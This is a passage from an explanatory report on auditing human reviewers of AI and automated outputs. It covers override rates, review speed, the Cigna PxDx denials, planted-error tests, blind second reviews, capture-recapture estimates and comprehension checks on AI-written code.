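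*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that habitually overriding alerts can lead doctors to miss the ones that matter. It also notes that alert systems have been associated with reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among hospital inpatients. A system can evidently be useful even if doctors dismiss most of its alerts, as long as they heed the right ones.

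Some researchers therefore examine both how many alerts were overridden and whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies on both questions, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examines both at two Saudi hospitals. This is a big improvement, but the share of appropriate overrides can still mislead when most alerts are wrong.

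Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are correct, and each overrides 900. The first doctor heeds 80 correct warnings and 20 wrong ones. The second heeds 100 warnings at random, which on average means 10 correct ones and 90 wrong ones. An auditor who checks the overrides would find about 98% of the first doctor's appropriate (880 of 900) and 90% of the second's (810 of 900). Both figures look respectable, even though the first doctor overrode 20 correct warnings and the second overrode 90.

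Comparing the override rates for wrong and right outputs exposes the second doctor. The first doctor overrides 98% of wrong warnings and 20% of right ones. The second overrides 90% of both, so whether the warning was right made no difference to the decision. The same comparison works for a code reviewer who overrides only 2% of an agent's changes. It requires ground truth for at least a sample of outputs, including some that the reviewer accepted.

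### How long a review has to take

Time per item is mainly useful for ruling out a careful reading. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about nine minutes to read the median change at He and colleagues' company, which is 61 lines. A reviewer who regularly approves such changes in 30 seconds is either not reading them or reading them outside the recorded time.

The 400-line figure comes from a study at the technology company Cisco that ended in 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, 50 developers completed 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, analyzed the results. A blog post by Conley quotes the study's finding that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found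 fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

Cisco's reviewers found less when they went faster than roughly 400 lines an hour, though people can certainly read faster than that. The article suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". A 61-line change would take just under four minutes at 1,000 lines an hour.

Neither limit is firm. Reviewers presumably read simple code faster, and they would find few defects in it at any speed. The reviews also averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the maximum the article recommends, so they were not typical of good practice.

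*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) gives better evidence for a slower pace. It analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that review speed affected how many defects reviewers removed, even after allowing for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half the defects in the code. At 200 lines an hour, the 61-line change would take about 18 minutes, twice the Cisco figure. McIntosh and colleagues describe the programs as student projects, so experienced engineers working on familiar code may not need that long.

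It is therefore reasonable to expect the review of a typical change of this size to take nine minutes, and to ask questions if it takes less than four. These figures don't fit every change. A reviewer can approve the deletion of a 2,000-line file in a minute, and a second look after a small correction should be quick.

Logs seldom record reading time. Software that records how long the review page stayed open also counts time the reviewer spent away from it. McIntosh and colleagues had only the time between a developer submitting a change and a reviewer approving it. They called a review hasty if that time was too short to read the change at 200 lines an hour. This method misses a reviewer who left a change overnight and then approved it in ten seconds, so they counted too few hasty reviews. They regard the ones they did count as certainly rushed, which is nearly right, but a reviewer who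 watched the author write the code could approve it at once and still understand it.

Batch approval can make reviews look faster than they were. A reviewer may read ten changes during the morning and then approve them all within 20 seconds, which would show up in the log as two seconds per change. If the log shows when the session began, dividing the length of the whole session by the number of changes gives a better estimate.

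An analyst can also check whether review time rises with the length of the change. Most people who read the code will take much longer over 300 lines than over 15. If a reviewer spends about a minute on both, the length doesn't seem to affect how they review. Lunch breaks add noise to this comparison, but they shouldn't inflate the recorded times for long changes more than for short ones.

### The Cigna doctors

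A well-known case of suspiciously quick approval comes from American health insurance. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag tests and treatments that did not match its list of accepted diagnoses. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each.

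The doctors signed in batches, so the 1.2 seconds might not include reading they had done earlier, but former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

The number of denials also suggests that reviews were very short. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have averaged less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation doesn't use recorded review times, so windows left open and claims processed in batches can't distort it.

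The denials may still have been correct. Muney said that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of Cigna customers' appeals against denials succeeded, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If both percentages hold for PxDx, appeals would reverse about 4% of all denials, and nobody would know how many of the 95% that weren't appealed were mistaken. The claims typically involved a few hundred dollars, so many people may have paid a bill they could have contested.

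What made the Cigna case look like rubber-stamping was the doctor's signature on the letter, which implied that a person had reviewed the claim.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* called PxDx a "simple tool" that the press had "grossly mischaracterized". In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

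Patients filed that lawsuit in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna's doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". The judge dismissed part of the case in March 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge ruled that some of the legal claims were filed too late and that three plaintiffs lacked standing to complain that PxDx had denied their treatment.

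Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that written arguments on that request run until March 2027. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. It has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews complied with the law. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

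### Differences between reviewers and over a shift

Comparing reviewers is fairest when they receive similar work. Suppose the software assigns changes at random and the team refuses 15% of them on first review. A typical reviewer would refuse none of their first 10 changes about one time in five, so that record is weak evidence of a problem. Refusing none of 40 would happen only about one time in 670, so it is worth looking into. When managers assign the work, a reviewer with a low refusal rate may just be getting the easy changes.

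Speed is harder to compare, since reviewers' speeds in the Cisco study varied widely even when the files, authors and review sizes were similar. Override rates can also be informative when they don't vary. In the study of two university hospitals, they did not differ significantly between the hospitals or between junior grades of doctor. If everyone dismisses the warnings at the same rate, the problem probably lies more with the warnings than with any particular doctor.

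A few very active people can also distort a team's average. He and colleagues reported medians because a handful of very high-volume reviewers skewed the means. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar problem among contributors to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely than others to be reviewed by someone other than the author, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests it came mostly from a few prolific people. A manager who finds this pattern should talk to those people before writing a rule for everyone.

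An analyst can look for fatigue over a shift by numbering each reviewer's decisions from the start of a session and comparing refusals and time per line between early and late decisions. A fall in refusals like the one in Anthropic's test of permission prompts would suggest fatigue. In ordinary work, the same pattern can appear without fatigue because people review difficult changes first and leave trivial ones for the end of the day. They also read faster once they know the code. Shuffling the queue would remove the effect of reviewing difficult changes first, but not the effect of growing familiarity with the code.

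The Cisco article recommends stopping a review after an hour, or 90 minutes at most. The one-hour limit comes partly from arithmetic, since reviewing the maximum of 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. A team with enough data would do better to look for when its own reviewers start to miss more.

### When the record becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Strathern 1997). He and colleagues could test this at their company, which had set a target for merged pull requests. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the share of pull requests with ten or fewer lines fell from 31% to 22%. He and colleagues found no sign of gaming in their other checks either, though they could not measure the value of the extra code.

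One recommendation is that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how deeply. Targets for depth would be much easier to game, because writing a comment takes less work than writing a change. A reviewer who needs fewer approvals without comments can type "looks good" or paste in a remark from a chatbot. One who needs a lower approval rate can send changes back over spacing and approve them an hour later. If a manager wants more overrides, the reviewer can reword a line of each AI output without checking what the output does.

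Reviewers can game time targets too. They can leave the page open during a meeting or use a script to space out a batch of approvals. A reviewer worried about comparisons with colleagues can choose easy changes or copy the team's average. Signing out and back in may make the end of a long shift look like the start of a new one.

Cigna's doctors, by contrast, had an incentive not to open files, because doing so would have made them look slower. ProPublica reports that they received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

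Logs from before anyone announced a target make a good baseline because reviewers are less likely to have gamed them. Comparing how often reviewers override wrong outputs with how often they override right ones also gives a measure that is harder to fake, since the easiest way to improve it is to find out which outputs are wrong. This no longer holds if the reviewers themselves decide what counts as an error.

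### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

The table below is an invented log for two reviewers who received changes at random from the same queue. The last row is based on a later examination of all 100 changes by an independent engineer, who found four faulty ones in each reviewer's share.

| Record | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes decided | 50 | 50 |
| Approved at first decision | 47 (94%) | 47 (94%) |
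| Silent approvals | 38 | 9 |
| Median time, changes under 20 lines | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Median time, changes over 200 lines | 36 minutes | 1 minute |
| Refusals in first and second half of shift | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| Faulty changes refused | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Reviewers A and B have identical approval rates. Counting silent approvals would wrongly suggest that A is less careful, because A leaves no comment when there is nothing to say, while B writes "nice work" under almost everything. The timing of the refusals doesn't help either, because three refusals scattered at random would all fall in the first half of the shift about 12% of the time.

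A's refusals are strong evidence of judgement. Someone who refused three of the 50 changes at random would pick three faulty ones only once in 4,900 attempts. B's misses are much weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who reads everything and catches half of all faults would still miss all four one time in 16.

The time records suggest that B approves changes without reviewing them properly. Approving over 200 lines in a minute means reading more than 12,000 an hour, and B spends no longer on a long change than on a short one. But B may read the code in an editor first and open the review page only to approve it. B's manager could check the editor's history, or ask B what one of the long changes does.

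## Planted errors and blind second reviews

In the invented log of reviewers A and B, an independent engineer had to examine 100 changes to find eight faulty ones. A team can avoid most of that work by planting errors in the review queue, because it knows where those errors are before anyone reviews them.

### Running the test

The team starts by choosing realistic faults, such as bugs that earlier reviewers approved and someone discovered later. Each fault should be serious enough to justify rejecting the work under the team's own standard, and a colleague who hasn't seen it should confirm that a careful reader can find it.

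The planted error should also be one that the automated checks miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught all five textbook errors planted in short Python functions on every attempt. If an AI tool flags the error first, the human reviewer can copy its comment, and the test then measures the tool instead of the reviewer.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists faults suitable for planting in research papers, although it used them to test AI reviewers. One changes a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in the abstract but leaves the results unchanged. Another reverses a statement that the training and test data didn't overlap. A reader can catch either fault without outside knowledge because another passage in the same paper contradicts it.

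Next, the team inserts the faults at a known rate, such as one in 50 items, with one fault per item. It chooses the items and reviewers at random, and someone who does no reviewing keeps the list of planted faults.

A catch counts only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, so rejecting the change because of its variable names doesn't count. The team should also examine a sample of the ordinary items that reviewers rejected, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. Airport security researchers also count both hits and false alarms, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains.

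The software must then block the faulty version from merging, whatever the reviewer decides, and restore the correct version. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the dangerous commands it showed to 1,053 testers.

Finally, the team divides the number of faults caught by the number planted. This share estimates r × d, the product in the approval-rate formula. If the reviewer never refuses sound work, the defect prevalence follows:

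p = share of real items refused ÷ share of planted faults caught

The result can distinguish between the two earlier cases, which both had a 97% approval rate. If the reviewer catches all 100 planted faults, p, the prevalence of real faults, is about 3%. If the reviewer catches only 15, p is about 20%. But if the planted faults are twice as easy to catch as the real ones, the calculated p is half the true prevalence.

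Planting both blatant and subtle faults can help distinguish reviewers who don't read the work from those who can't recognise the problem. A reviewer who catches nearly every blatant fault but only 40% of the subtle ones is probably reading the work and needs help with the subject, while one who catches 40% of both is probably leaving most items unread.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports run a test like this all the time. Threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. The weapon exists only in the picture, so nobody has to remove anything if the screener misses it. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

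It also measures each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of projected threat images. They asked 51 of the screeners to rate how realistic a sample of 600 images was. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, after correction for the number of missed images in the sample. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray,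 but only 8% of those showing a bag.

The 88% hit rate therefore probably overstates how well screeners would detect real weapons. But even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest (54 of every 66). Screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test, so the hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would miss.

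### Journal papers with deliberate mistakes

Medical journals have run similar tests on peer reviewers, with much worse results. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

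For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers and gave them to reviewers at the medical journal BMJ. Two researchers independently counted the major errors each report identified, without knowing who had written it or whether that reviewer had received training. In a later analysis of 607 reviewers, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

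Reviewers who had attended a training workshop or used a self-taught training package found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 in the control group. The benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from a wider set of studies that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

These reviews could still be genuine even though the reviewers found only three errors in ten. About 70% of the reviewers who completed at least two reviews correctly recommended rejecting the first paper. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting it.

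The large number of errors also made each paper easier to reject. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each of nine errors will find at least one about 95% of the time, but would find a single fatal error only 29% of the time. A team that wants to know how often faulty work gets approved should therefore plant one error per item and use more items.

Results from a single planted error can mislead too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The low detection rate may reflect how obscure the flaw was as much as how carefully the reviewers read.

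### Faults planted in code

Few recent experiments have measured whether human reviewers catch faults planted in AI-written code. The closest is Dissanayake and colleagues' test with hidden defects. Two other experiments from 2026 examined whether reviewers treat code differently when they believe an AI wrote it.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

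Developers describe themselves as stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Singh's participants judged a small revision rather than a whole pull request, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that a team should test how strict its reviewers are instead of asking them.

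In the second experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers had planted faults such as a wrong variable or function call, which leave the code valid but make it do the wrong thing. They also labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the original code. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it carried the label, but scanned it no more thoroughly.

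Khojah and colleagues chose not to score how many faults participants found, so their study doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Reading time is worth recording together with the number of faults found, because a reviewer can look at a line for a long time without realising it is wrong.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss real ones. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that remains reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

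upper limit on m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is still about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires catching all of about 300 planted errors. Both limits apply only to faults like the planted ones.

Comparisons also need a lot of data. Suppose a team wants to know whether reviewers catch fewer faults late in the day than early in it. If the true detection rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of planted errors needed in each group is:

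n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 70% rate takes about 62 planted errors per group, while distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 199.

These numbers are hard to reach with a single reviewer. Someone who reviews 20 changes a week, one in 50 of which contains a planted error, will see 30 planted errors in about a year and a half. Ten such reviewers would see 62 in just under four months, but one person who catches nothing could go unnoticed in their combined score. If the other nine catch 95% of planted errors, the team still averages about 86%.

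Showing that a reviewer reads nothing takes far fewer planted errors than showing that a reviewer is careful. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors would miss five in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so missing all five is strong evidence of a problem, provided a colleague has confirmed that the errors were fair.

### Blind second reviews

A team can also check reviewers against real faults by asking someone else to review the same work. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict or comments, since knowing a colleague approved a change makes it tempting to agree. Reviewing a random sample of approvals again shows how often faulty work gets through, and doing the same with a sample of refusals shows how often the first reviewer rejects sound work.

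*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a similar check on 119 manuscripts reporting medical trials. Two specialists in systematic reviews judged whether each manuscript properly reported eight aspects of the trial, and whether its authors had switched the main outcome. The study treated these nine judgments as the correct answers. The usual peer reviewers matched an average of 5.03 of them, compared with the 4.5 expected from tossing a coin. Researchers who had never reviewed such a paper matched 6.39 with the help of an online checklist. The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, who may have noticed gaps that they didn't think worth mentioning.

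Second reviewers also miss things. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults in a large change and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 faults on both lists. B has found half of A's faults. If B finds half of all faults, and B found 10, there must be about 20:

total faults ≈ (A's faults × B's faults) ÷ shared faults = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

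The reviewers found 16 different faults between them, and an estimated 4 remain. To make this estimate, the team needs to know which faults each reviewer found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) specifies three counts: faults found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Here they are 6, 4 and 6.

With so few faults, the estimate is rough. A standard 95% range runs from the 16 faults already found to about 25, so anywhere from zero to nine may remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate. The method also gives no estimate when neither reviewer finds anything, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

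The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both reviewers find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap heavily and the formula underestimates the total. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains that more elaborate versions allow some faults to be harder to find than others.

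An AI summary can have the same effect. Suppose the change contains 40 faults, and both reviewers first read the same summary, which lists five of them. Each reviewer confirms those five. Among the other 35, A finds 7 and B finds 5 independently, so on average they share one. A's list again has 12 faults and B's has 10, with 6 shared. The formula gives a total of 20 faults with 4 unfound, but 24 remain unfound.

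The summary may also cause both reviewers to miss the same fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a test in which an AI reviewer examined a function with a planted error in how it estimated values between known points. On all five attempts, the reviewer instead raised a concern about the order of the data and declared the implementation correct. Two people who began with that review might both check the order, find no problem and approve the function.

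Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own findings before they open the summary. If they have already read it, the team can leave out the five faults it mentioned and apply the formula to the rest. In the example, (7 × 5) ÷ 1 gives 35, or 40 with the five added back. An estimate that depends on a single shared fault is very unstable, but it at least gives the team a reason not to trust the figure of 4.

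Using different AI tools helps only partly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Capture-recapture can't reliably count faults of a kind that no reviewer notices, but planting some is a good way to discover that reviewers miss them.

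### Realism, trust and consent

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the 100 errors compare with those in real papers. Unrealistic errors are often easier to spot, so a reviewer who misses them has probably done badly, but catching them is weaker evidence of a good review. A team can make the test more realistic by reusing its own past bugs, though the reviewer may notice that the change undoes an old fix.

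Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test. Airport screeners recognise some projected weapons because they look artificial, and could start searching for badly merged images instead of weapons. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers searched the literature and found that the papers were altered versions of published ones. Some of them then assumed the papers must be good, while others looked harder for errors.

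A team can make planted errors harder to recognise by having several people write them and by retiring each one after use. It also has to plant some where they blend in less well. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the projected weapon images in bags, where they look realistic, but still putting some in trays, so that screeners keep checking the trays.

The test can damage trust, especially if managers punish people for a few misses. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults will miss at least one of five planted errors 41% of the time. It is fairer to report results for the whole team and look into individual cases only after repeated misses. Authors should also have a say in whether errors are added to their work. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers got permission from the journal and the papers' corresponding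 authors before adding ten errors to each manuscript.

Deceiving reviewers is harder to justify than telling them about the test, but *The present and future of peer review* notes that informed consent is difficult to obtain and that people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. Only 48% of the reviewers assessed for the BMJ trial took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67), so a test limited to willing participants may make reviewers look better than they are.

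A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that planted errors will appear and ask for their consent, without saying when. There is some evidence that this wouldn't change the result much. In Godlee's trial, one group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and the groups' performance did not differ significantly.

If the announcement makes reviewers more careful, they should catch more real faults too. Planting errors also makes faults less rare, which tends to improve detection. The detection rate measured during the programme may therefore be higher than the rate before it. To find out how carefully people reviewed before the announcement, the team can order blind second reviews of changes that reviewers had already approved by then.

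## Testing whether reviewers understand what they approved

Planted-error tests require a team to tamper with the work, but a team can instead ask reviewers about changes they have already approved. A reviewer who can't say what a change does could hardly have judged whether it was safe, so a wrong answer is evidence that the review was nominal. A right answer is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have got it from an AI-written explanation. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 78% of respondents reported using AI to explain or understand existing code.

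### Four kinds of question

Suppose a coding agent changes a shop's website to retry a payment if the bank doesn't reply within five seconds. The agent writes in its description that each payment carries an identifier, so the bank will ignore duplicates. But the code creates a new identifier for every attempt. If the bank takes the first payment and replies late, the customer pays twice.

The team could ask the reviewer to predict what happens when the bank takes the money but replies after seven seconds. A reviewer who repeats the description will wrongly say that the customer pays once. A correct prediction shows that the reviewer can follow the code through a new case, but not that they did so before approving, and in this example they evidently didn't. The team can check the answer by running the code, without an expert. If the description had been accurate, though, a reviewer could have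 passed by repeating it, so the best cases to ask about are ones the description leaves out.

Asking why the change is safe is the easiest test to cheat. The reviewer can copy the sentence about duplicates, which shows that they know the argument for the change but not that they checked it. To answer a follow-up question, such as where the code creates the identifier and how often that line runs, they have to return to the code. Some reviewers may have little information about the change except its description. Developers quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complained that reviewing AI-written code means "reconstructing intent".

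A harder question is what else the change affects. For example, the shop's checkout page might give up after eight seconds and report that the payment failed, even though the second attempt then succeeds. A reviewer who points this out understands how the change fits into the wider system, which the changed lines alone wouldn't reveal. A summary of those lines wouldn't help much, but an agent with access to the whole codebase could list the affected parts for the reviewer to recite.

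The team can also wait a few days before asking the reviewer about a change. The delay makes it harder to repeat a half-remembered summary, but only if the reviewer can't reopen the summary before answering. A good answer then shows that the reviewer still understands the change, which will matter if somebody has to repair it. A bad answer is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since careful reviewers forget details too.

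### Understanding after working with AI

Most experiments have tested people on code they produced with AI, rather than on code they approved for someone else. In Anthropic's randomised study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

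The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. Anthropic reports averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing, so the study didn't measure how much either group would remember a week later.

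How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while two who had it write their code and then asked it questions to improve their understanding averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the gap may reflect differences between the participants themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every use of an AI explanation as cheating.

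In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe, then gave them an unannounced test on their own code. Some students used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on the test. How well a student's game worked was a poor indicator of how well the student understood it.

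Agent users did worse at recalling what their code contained and explaining what parts of it were for, but not at predicting what would happen if someone altered a given snippet. People can often work that out from the snippet itself, even if they haven't read it before. That can't be the whole explanation, since the questions about purpose also concerned particular snippets, but it may also be why Shen and Tamkin found the smallest gap on code reading.

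A team can check whether a reviewer is able to review a change by asking the same question about it twice, first without the code and then with it. A reviewer who fails the first time but passes the second has the ability, but either didn't read the code or has forgotten it. One who fails both times probably lacks the ability. Beginners in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) often reported that they didn't know the Python conventions or library functions in AI-generated code.

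In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding by asking participants to find errors in code. The 35 participants each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenters then put errors into all three programs. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote by hand, 80% in the code they produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in the code they had never seen.

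A code reviewer is usually in the third position, reading code that someone or something else wrote. Oertel's participants missed a third of the errors in that position, even though they knew the program contained some and their only task was to find them. Running the code would have helped, but they weren't allowed to. Using the chatbot reduced understanding modestly by comparison. It saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, and they then spent half a minute longer looking for errors and found fewer. The loss of understanding could be much larger with a program too big to reread in a few minutes.

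Not every study has found that AI assistance reduces comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), students changing an existing application scored 48% on comprehension with GitHub's Copilot and 52% without it, not a significant difference. Oertel and colleagues report that the study had 15 participants. All of the participants had already worked on the same application without Copilot, and what they learned then may have hidden a loss of comprehension. Those who actively verified the code understood it better than those who passively accepted Copilot's answers.

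### Whether people know what they don't understand

Reviewers' ratings of their own understanding are informative, but they can be too generous to reveal many problems. Oertel and colleagues had 33 participants rate their understanding of their handwritten program and the chatbot's from 1 to 5 before searching for errors. Eighteen gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated the handwritten one higher and 3 rated the chatbot's higher. Participants who gave higher ratings found errors faster, and Balepur and colleagues also found that self-ratings rose with real understanding. But nobody in the Oertel study rated their handwritten code below 4, and only 6 of the 33 rated the chatbot's code below 4.

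People may judge their understanding of code less accurately when they had no part in writing it. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at a given point. The programmers often misjudged whether the assertions were correct and complete, and were too confident in their answers. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

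Explanations can still help people understand code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that displays short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in the code editor. This result is compatible with the earlier one if explanations help people learn what code does without helping them notice that it is wrong. A reviewer could then pass a comprehension test honestly and still approve the code that causes the double payment.

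### What developers tell vendors

Three surveys from companies that sell code-checking or testing tools suggest that developers often approve AI-written code they don't fully understand. All three rely on what respondents said about themselves or their teams, and the companies benefit if buyers think human review is failing.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

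In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many of those reviews must end with someone approving details they don't understand. Those reviews can still be a substantive check of the code's intent. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. If the respondents are right, many reviewers would fail the question about the checkout page even if they had read the change carefully.

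The headline figure in TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) covers tests as well as code, and it counts a team that merged such work once the same as one that does so every day. The company's figures for teams that regularly merge AI output they don't understand are much lower, at 29% of teams that use one AI model to grade another's work and 15% of other teams. The press release doesn't give the sample size.

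Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers at large companies and found that 96% don't fully trust AI output, but only 48% always verify it before committing it. Not fully trusting AI code is sensible, and the other 52% include developers who check it nearly every time. ITPro also reports that 38% found AI-generated code harder to review than a colleague's. ITPro later claimed that half of developers don't bother to check AI code, based on an unnamed survey that may be Sonar's. If so, the later article misstated the finding, which was that about half don't always check.

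### Choosing which approvals to question

People prepare differently when they expect a test. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments in which people who handed part of a task to an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test. This deficit almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming. So, as with planted errors, a team can measure normal reviewing only by asking about approvals reviewers made before it announced the tests. After that, reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which approvals the team will ask about.

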